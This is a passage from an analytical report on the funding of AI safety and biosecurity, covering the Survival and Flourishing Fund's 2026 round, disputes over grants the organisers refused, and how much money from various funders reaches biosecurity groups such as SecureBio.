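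The track totals don't necessarily mean that the fund has turned from catastrophic risk to civil liberties, because a track is a group of evaluators. Applicants can flag their work for the Freedom Track, but every evaluator can support any eligible application. The $31.22m is the amount allocated on the judgement of three people, or $10.4m each, compared with $2.2m for each Main Track evaluator.

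Those three people may care deeply about extinction. In 2025, the track had Mowshowitz as one of its evaluators and supplied nearly all the money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone.

The same three tracks also operated in 2024, before Moskovitz joined, when Tallinn was the round's only funder, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The fund had also exceeded its expected giving before 2026.

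The Freedom Track exceeded its estimate by $27m to $29m, which is close to the $29.03m that Moskovitz added. Manifund's totals don't show which funder followed whom, so we can't conclude from them that he followed the track's evaluators.

### What each funder is paying for

The individual grants are better evidence than the track totals, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Tallinn's and Moskovitz's contributions to each grant separately. Tallinn is the only funder of 45 of the 115 grants, and those 45 are worth $15.0m including matching pledges. Both men are funding the other 70, often in very unequal amounts. Moskovitz is giving $1m to Dovetail, an AI safety research group, while Tallinn is giving it $19,000. Tallinn is giving up to $1.08m to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and Moskovitz is giving it $3,000.

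Each of the two funders seems to have spent his money much as he would have alone. The S-process makes this easy because the funders don't have to agree on a common list. If having two funders had diluted the mission, they would probably have settled on projects that both found acceptable.

Only five of the grants, worth about $2.8m or 4% of the round, look far removed from catastrophic risk or the effects of AI. Two longevity groups, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and Less Death, are due to receive $2.11m between them. The other three grants are for a health-care AI project at Berkeley, a group that promotes self-governing jurisdictions and one that studies animal communication. This count is rough because it is based on very short descriptions, and someone stricter could easily add to it.

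Moskovitz is supplying 90% of the longevity money, which is the clearest sign in the list that a new donor widened the range of causes the round funds. It is weak evidence, though, because Tallinn had already funded longevity research and a campaign to give rivers legal rights.

### Climate, animals and human enhancement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund broadened its giving more deliberately in 2026 through three themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. It says it wanted to support different types of organisation and expand into new causes. Tallinn was its only named funder when it announced the rounds, so there is little reason to think that Moskovitz prompted them.

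It connects each theme to AI. AI could speed up the spread of clean energy but also increase demand for power. How people treat animals now may influence the values they build into AI. People who can enhance their intelligence might have a better chance of keeping pace with AI. But the climate and animal rounds also accept projects with no link to AI, such as carbon capture or alternatives to meat.

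Whether the fund's animal welfare round counts as mission drift depends on whether the mission is defined by the fund's stated purpose or by its past grants. The stated purpose is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and the fund is highly confident that animals are sentient, so the round fits that purpose and might even seem overdue. It is still a change of direction from the fund's past grants, most of which went to AI safety.

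The change is fairly small. The three rounds have their own evaluators and total $6m to $12m. They were 30% of what the fund planned to give in 2026, but would be only 9% to 16% after the Main Round's growth. In *Open Thread 428*, the writer Scott Alexander, an evaluator in 2026, described them as auxiliary tracks and thought the main track would probably stick to its existing agenda.

Keeping the themes separate also spares evaluators from weighing a dollar for AI safety against a dollar for carbon capture, which would make their job much harder. Mowshowitz complained that the Main Round already asked evaluators to answer many questions at once and combine conflicting considerations into a single value for each extra dollar. He saw no way to fix this without making the process even more complicated.

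A fund's staff can change its scope without pressure from donors. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the new fund will concentrate on catastrophic risks but is open to other work that helps the arrival of advanced AI go well. Giving What We Can won't rely on its old evaluation of the fund's predecessor. Donors could reasonably be as cautious whenever a fund adds a cause, whether its staff or its donors wanted the change.

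### Grants the organisers wouldn't handle

The biggest dispute of the 2026 round was about narrowing the mission. Evaluators wanted to make some grants that Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the rounds, refused to handle. The company says it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps arrange, and may decline one if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits.

The evaluator's essay *SFF is very suboptimal* mentions confusing new eligibility policies, some meant to keep the fund from supporting a large share of "advocacy" projects. The author thought these policies wasted evaluators' time, left several groups of people uncertain and could exclude good projects. Another evaluator commented that the fund had suggested waiting to write about their main concern until it settled its policy in September.

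The company consulted a new Advisory Organizations Panel on grants whose effects people disagreed about. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company invited organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Early messages to evaluators and speculation grantors described the panel as voting on grants, with the power to approve or veto them. The company now says that this was a mistake and that the panel only advises. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the confusion.

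Ashkie also published an update on 9 September, *What to Expect from SFC*. Manifund quotes him as saying that, because of the problems with the process, the company did not facilitate some applications that evaluators had recommended. The company said it didn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. This didn't rule out all campaigning, since PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, is due to receive about $1.5m from the round.

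Even without a veto, the panel has awkward conflicts of interest. Its four named members are the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All except the Center for Human-Compatible AI are on the round's grant list, for a total of about $2.4m. Andrew Critch, one of the company's two board members, works part-time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. These organisations know the field well, but they also compete for money and influence. Five more members have chosen not to be named.

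The company normally tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but only its staff and the funders can see what each organisation said. This lets members speak freely, but makes it harder for an applicant to find out whether a rival objected or to correct a mistake.

None of this shows that a second funder blurred the mission. In its account of the panel, the company says it refused grants because of its own judgement of the risks, and it could have refused the same grants if Tallinn had been the only funder. It expects to decline more AI grants and consult the panel more often if AI makes the world more chaotic.

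### The grant to John Wentworth

The next refusal involved the funders themselves and a grant to John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. On 3 October, the fund withdrew its recommendation, three days after announcing it in the round's published results. According to Manifund, the fund said that Wentworth had made public statements that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", and that the funders would not pay the rest of the grant.

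The stated reason concerned Wentworth's remarks, not the quality of the research. Wentworth responded on 8 October with a post titled *On Kink & Status in the Rationalist Community*, according to Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*. Having two funders in the round didn't protect the grant, because they withdrew together.

In an interview on the same podcast, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, complained that another well-known person in AI safety had behaved in public in a way that made it harder for her to do her work "in the public eye". A funder with a hundred grantees might drop one for a similar reason, to protect the reputation of the others. But a researcher who expects this has a reason to keep quiet about anything a funder might dislike, including subjects unrelated to the grant.

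No funder on Lightcone Commons can block another's grant, so either Tallinn or Moskovitz could still have paid Wentworth if only the other had objected.

Lightcone Commons also has no special tracks or themed rounds, because Habryka thought they were too opinionated for neutral infrastructure. The platform therefore has very little mission of its own to blur, and each funder brings its own. The drawback is that most of its grants could go to other causes if enough new funders joined. Mowshowitz would be happy for mainstream foundations to adopt it, even if they mostly funded things that seem less important to him.

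### Humanity AI's broader aims

Some funding vehicles have broad aims from the start. In October 2025 ten large American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI and committed $500m to it over five years. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and the economy, and security.

Several of these priorities match what the members already funded. Mellon, for example, is a major supporter of the arts and humanities, and the Lumina Foundation works on education after high school. It is probably easier to bring ten foundations together around a list in which each can find its own interests, but such a list also makes it harder to say what the coalition would turn down.

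The foundations never promised to concentrate on catastrophic risk, so this isn't drift. They want AI to serve ordinary people, and many of the harms they worry about are already happening. The Fairness Track addresses similar concerns. Still, a group studying how people might lose control of advanced AI would have to compete with projects on jobs, schools and elections. If the foundations spread the money evenly over time, Humanity AI will have about $100m a year, well over the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63m Main Round. A safety group that needed another funder could easily be tempted to change its plans to match the foundations' priorities.

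### How grantees change to fit their funders

A grantee can start to drift from its mission while applying for grants. It might describe the same AI safety research as a defence of freedom in one application and as a way to help the powerless in another. This does little harm beyond wasting time if only the wording changes, but it becomes a problem when the group takes on new work to make the description true.

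Project grants add to the pressure. Suppose a group that develops pathogen detection has $1m a year to spend as it likes. It wins project grants that provide $500,000 for the work plus 15%, or $75,000, for shared costs such as rent and accounting. If the projects' actual share of those costs is $150,000, or 30% of the $500,000, the group must cover the other $75,000 from its own $1m. Its income has grown by more than half, but it has 7.5% less to spend on pathogen detection. The director also has more people to report to.

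General support avoids much of this problem. Every grant on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list is for general support, although some support a single project inside a larger institution. A group with general support from five funders has much less reason to change its plans than one with five project grants.

### How more funders can protect a mission

Having several funders can also help a grantee resist pressure to accept a condition. A group that gets 10% of its income from a funder can refuse and cut its budget by a tenth, while one that gets 70% from a single funder may have to agree or close.

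In an example from outside this field, the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Python programming language, turned down a $1.5m US government grant in 2025 because its terms ruled out diversity programmes. The foundation's mission includes supporting a diverse and international community of programmers. The board voted unanimously to refuse the money, a decision that Willison (2025), one of its members, called tough. If the foundation had broken the terms, the government might have demanded the money back after the foundation had spent it, which could have destroyed the organisation.

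By refusing the grant, the foundation kept to its mission but had less money to pursue it, even though other donors responded. In *Does the PSF plan to violate US federal anti-discrimination laws?*, an online discussion of the decision, one commenter guessed that the announcement might have brought in a six-figure sum, but not $1.5m. Another regretted losing the valuable work that the grant would have paid for.

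Having more funders can also protect work that one donor finds embarrassing or doesn't want to answer for, as Good Ventures' departure from several areas showed. The S-process may even help the same donor support such work. Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, but Moskovitz is now giving it $3.01m through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, his largest grant in the round. He is also giving $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, although Good Ventures had been wary of working with the political right.

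A grant made by following an evaluator is a weaker personal endorsement than one from a donor's own foundation. That could have made it easier for Moskovitz to give to these groups, though he may also have changed his mind about them. The money also makes Lightcone less dependent on Tallinn, whose share of its 2026 recommendation is at most $671,000. Habryka should now find it a little easier to enforce Lightcone Commons' rules against Tallinn, but harder to enforce them against Moskovitz.

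## How much of this money reaches biosecurity

Several of these vehicles include engineered pandemics in their mission but spend most of their money on AI. A biosecurity group that lost its main funder would therefore have fewer alternatives than an AI safety group of the same size. Groups that work on AI-enabled biological risk, such as the danger that a chatbot could help someone make a virus, have more options because they can appeal to both AI safety and biosecurity funders.

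### What each vehicle gives

The estimates below come from grant lists and the funders' own figures. The ranges depend on how much of a mixed grant counts as biosecurity.

| Vehicle | Period | Given to biosecurity | Share of its giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $65m | About 16% of its AI safety and biosecurity total |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $2.3m to $2.9m | 7% to 8% |
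| Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | 2025 | $0.15m to $0.6m | 9% to 36% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | At least $17.2m | Unknown |
| BlueDot seed grants | 2026 | No published total | Unknown |
| Transformative AI Fund | 2026 | No published grants by 1 November | Unknown |
| Sentinel Bio | Any year | Unclear | Nearly all |

Coefficient Giving gave more than 20 times as much to biosecurity in 2025 as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Founders Pledge fund combined. Its biosecurity funding has also kept pace with its AI safety funding. By its own figures, biosecurity received about 15% of the combined total for the two areas in 2024 and 16% in 2025. If biosecurity grants continue at the rate of the first eight months of 2026, they will reach about $225m this year, or 18% of the combined total if AI safety gets $1bn.

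A group that Coefficient doesn't already fund may still struggle to get any of this money. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* (2026), the team's open call closed on 11 May, and it isn't sure when it will hold another. People can email proposals in the meantime, but the team has a high bar for considering them and won't answer every one.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) is the best available count for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, based on a review of every grantee's website. It estimates that about $2.6m went to biosecurity and about $29.4m to AI. The biosecurity figure is the midpoint between a minimum, which includes only groups that clearly work mainly on biosecurity, and a maximum, which adds groups that may do so.

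Grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list match both ends of the range. The $754,000 for SecureBio and $1.5m for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, add up to the minimum. Adding $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and $60,000 for Panoplia Laboratories gives the maximum. The maximum may be slightly low, because a RAND centre that received $1.02m has also worked on biological risks from AI. Counting its whole grant would raise the maximum to $3.9m, or 11% of the round.

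The SecureDNA grant shows that a shared round can give a biosecurity group a real second funder. In early 2024 SecureDNA listed Open Philanthropy as its only philanthropic collaborator, according to a comment on *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*. Tallinn's $1.5m had no matching condition, and neither did SecureBio's grant.

But the two grants depended on a few enthusiasts. Main Track evaluators supplied 97% of the money, and the artificial evaluator supplied none. The Main Track then allocated slightly less in 2026 than in 2025, although the whole round nearly doubled, so biosecurity groups can't assume they will share in the fund's growth. Their total can also change a lot from year to year. They received only about $0.6m in the 2024 round, by a rougher count.

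Founders Pledge's clearest biosecurity grant in 2025 was $150,000 to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, for a government placement on AI and biosecurity. INHR's dialogue, partly on the same subject, adds $200,000. The top of the range also includes $250,000 for the Center for a New American Security to bring together experts from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The discussions cover cyber threats, export controls and safety standards as well as biological risk, so Founders Pledge's true biosecurity share is probably nearer the middle of the range.

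In July 2026 the fund gave $295,960 to Future Matters, which coordinates networks of about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity, according to Founders Pledge. All of these grants pay for policy work, meetings or coordination rather than laboratory research, detectors or protective equipment, which cost much more.

Founders Pledge may help biosecurity groups more through its members than through its fund. According to SoGive, Founders Pledge was recommending SecureBio to donors in January 2024, and its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* includes Blueprint Biosecurity. The list is incomplete, partly because of confidentiality, so outsiders can't add up what members give.

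BlueDot's seed grants unusually favour biosecurity. Manifund found that all ten projects on BlueDot's November list of ideas were in biosecurity. The list shows what BlueDot wants to fund rather than what it has funded, and BlueDot publishes no total for the programme.

The Transformative AI Fund supports biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI, because its staff see fewer opportunities in the rest of the field and have little expertise in it. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund covered engineered pathogens, but it is closing, and the two funds Longview still advertises cover AI and nuclear weapons.

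### The OpenAI Foundation and Sentinel Bio

The OpenAI Foundation could become the first funder in this group to rival Coefficient in biosecurity. It treats biosecurity as part of "AI resilience", but includes natural outbreaks as well as those that AI helps to cause. In July 2026 it announced that Dan Wattendorf would lead its bio-resilience programme.

As of 1 November, the Foundation still hadn't published a list of its AI resilience grants, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the money was for biosecurity.

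In one publicly disclosed grant, the Foundation awarded SecureBio $17.2m to expand an early-warning system for outbreaks. SecureBio sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without choosing in advance what to look for, so it could detect an engineered pathogen that no existing test would find. The grant is nearly seven times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total biosecurity giving in 2025.

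SecureBio had an advantage that other applicants may lack. It had discussed its work for months with two people at OpenAI, including co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who then moved to the Foundation and now runs its AI resilience team. In August, the Foundation still had a small team and no public application route for AI safety work.

The grant also creates a possible conflict of interest, because SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risk. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* says that the money will not influence what the group says about OpenAI's models or anyone else's, and that the Foundation agrees. This public commitment is useful, but the Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, and SecureBio would find it very hard to replace $17.2m if the relationship went wrong.

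OpenAI has also supported a project at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit whose work includes biosecurity. The project is an international system for sharing information about biological threats from AI. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reported that OpenAI chose the Initiative and 13 other organisations from more than 400 applicants.

Sentinel Bio is smaller and less well known, but it specialises in biosecurity, so it has expertise that most AI safety funds lack and doesn't need a connection to AI to justify a grant. Its goal is "taking pandemics off the table entirely". It describes itself as an independent nonprofit for research and grantmaking, with a small team and advisers in the US, the Netherlands and Singapore.

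Sentinel Bio also advises donors. Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* records that Sentinel Bio advised an outside donor to give $1,076,000 in general support to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the think tank that Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had left heavily dependent on one donor. Sentinel Bio's yearly giving is unclear, so it is hard to know how many groups it could help at once.

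Some grantees are starting to fund others. In July 2026, GCBR Organization Updates (2026) announced Blueprint Biosecurity's first call for proposals, on ways to detect biological threats without knowing the pathogen in advance. A new team will assess applicants' ideas, but the money may not come from a new source, since Blueprint has relied heavily on Open Philanthropy.

### Replacing SecureBio's donations

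SecureBio received about $6.8m in contributions in 2024. The table shows how many grants of each size it would take to raise that much in one year.

| Grant | Size | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund, top of its typical range | $150,000 | 46 |
| Founders Pledge fund, 2025 average | $168,000 | 41 |
| BlueDot seed grant, maximum | $200,000 | 34 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 grant to SecureBio | $754,000 | About 9 |
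| Sentinel Bio's recommendation for Johns Hopkins | $1.08m | 7 |
| OpenAI Foundation, grant to SecureBio | $17.2m | Fewer than 1 |

SecureBio couldn't get 34 seed grants from BlueDot in a year. One grant from each of the first five rows of the table would bring in about $2.35m, roughly a third of what it needs. Even that total is optimistic, because BlueDot's seed grants are for new projects and the Transformative AI Fund would pay only for work connected to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant alone would replace about six weeks of contributions.

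SecureBio would still have some donations if it lost Coefficient's funding. The $4m grant from November 2024 works out at $1.33m a year, and the first four grants in the table total $1.27m, so a good fundraiser might nearly replace that annual amount. But the $4m was one of several grants. Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $570,000 for early-warning work and $1.42m over three years for research, and Coefficient Giving lists another $3.43m for SecureBio's pathogen-monitoring project, the Nucleic Acid Observatory. Coefficient also funds the AI team through a separate multi-year grant.

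Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025, so the gap would probably be larger today. A group can grow quickly with the support of one confident funder, making its old budget a poor guide to what it would need in an emergency.

The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2m grant could let SecureBio continue much of its early-warning work if Coefficient left. Spread evenly over three years, the grant comes to about $5.7m a year, more than three quarters of SecureBio's 2024 revenue. But money for monitoring wastewater won't necessarily cover the salaries of the people who test AI models, and they would have good reason not to rely on the foundation for them, because it is OpenAI's largest nonprofit shareholder.

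SecureBio's AI team can earn some of its own income. SecureBio belongs to a group, led by FAR.AI, that won a three-year European Commission contract to monitor how AI could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats more accessible. SecureBio will supply existing tests, develop new ones and compare AI models with human experts. The contract makes the team less dependent on donors, but it must deliver what the Commission ordered, and such a contract may not cover research that no one has requested.

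A smaller organisation's lost funding is easier to replace. Blueprint Biosecurity would have needed about $900,000 to replace Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant, less than Sentinel Bio recommended for Johns Hopkins. But it couldn't have relied on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which, according to Longterm Wiki, gave it only $78,000 in 2024, about a twelfth of the amount needed.

New groups can also seek funding from Halcyon Futures, which helps start organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. It offers nonprofits seed grants of up to $3m, enough to pay for a small biosecurity team for several years. This makes it easier to found a group than to save an established one with a $7m budget.

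### Why new donors favour AI

Many of the new donors made their money in AI and already know people who work on AI safety. An engineer at Anthropic may be able to judge a proposal for testing a language model but not a respirator design. Nan Ransohoff, who estimated the size of the coming wave of philanthropy, expects much of the early spending to focus on making the transition to advanced AI go well.

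AI also seems more urgent to many funders because they can watch it improve. Coefficient's head of AI and biosecurity, for example, expects transformative AI sooner than she used to because of rapid technical progress, AI companies' growing revenue and her own daily use of the technology. Donors get no such reminders from work on defences against engineered pandemics, and if a defence works, they may never see the disaster it prevented.

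Grantees move into the fields that funders favor, either to follow the money or because they are responding to the same evidence. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* notes that many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's earlier grantees had moved mainly into AI over the previous year or two. It also reports an impression that the fund used to support a broader mix, including work on nuclear war and on recovering from any kind of catastrophe. As fewer groups work on other risks, a funder may conclude that those fields have fewer good opportunities, which makes it harder for new groups to start.

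Biosecurity groups can attract some AI money by working on AI-enabled threats, but how much depends on how broadly a funder defines that work. Testing whether a model can help someone make a virus clearly qualifies. Respirators are a less clear case, because their design has nothing to do with AI but they would protect people from a virus made with AI's help. The OpenAI Foundation seems to count such general defenses, since it is paying for early warning of any outbreak. The Transformative AI Fund might not support that kind of project if it reads its rule narrowly.

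### Whether biosecurity needs many funders

The shortage of biosecurity money in small funds might not matter much if the field mainly needs a few large grants. Stockpiling equipment or sequencing samples across a country costs millions of dollars, and twenty small grants can be a poor way to pay for it. It is also easier to keep the most sensitive applications secret when few people read them.

Expert review is another reason for concentration. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends a biosafety and biosecurity review of proposals that have already shown high scientific value (HSToday, *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders*). It also advises funders to write safety requirements into their grant agreements and to use World Health Organization standards where local rules are weak. A specialist team can do these reviews routinely. A fund that makes one biology grant a year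 would have to find an expert each time, though it could share an expert with other funds.

These are good arguments for specialist funders, but not for having only one. Two or three large funders could each keep a small staff of biologists without sending every application to dozens of people. They could also disagree about which defences to build. Coefficient's four-part plan may be right, but a group with an idea outside that plan needs another funder with the expertise to assess it and the money to support it.

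Much of the field's work isn't secret, either. For instance, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium has publicly asked for money on Manifund to finish standards for screening DNA orders. Manifund's *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)* explains what the standards are for and what the consortium would produce. A small donor can support work like this, or a policy researcher's salary, without needing to see anything dangerous.

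Groups whose technology has wider uses can also look for funding outside catastrophic-risk philanthropy. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* gives 2024 estimates of roughly $370m a year for the Wellcome Trust's biosecurity spending and about $330m for the Gates Foundation's. It also suggests that a company tracing the origins of engineered pathogens, for example, might find money in antibiotic resistance, a much better-funded field that uses many of the same methods.

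That route is less promising for groups that work on AI-enabled biological risk. In 2024 the same author guessed that philanthropists spent between $1m and $10m a year on it, and struggled to find work explicitly on the subject that had no funding from effective altruist donors, usually Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The OpenAI Foundation and the European Commission have since given such groups more options. But the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in an AI company and the Commission buys specific services, so a group that wants to criticise AI companies and choose its own research would still find Coefficient hard to replace.
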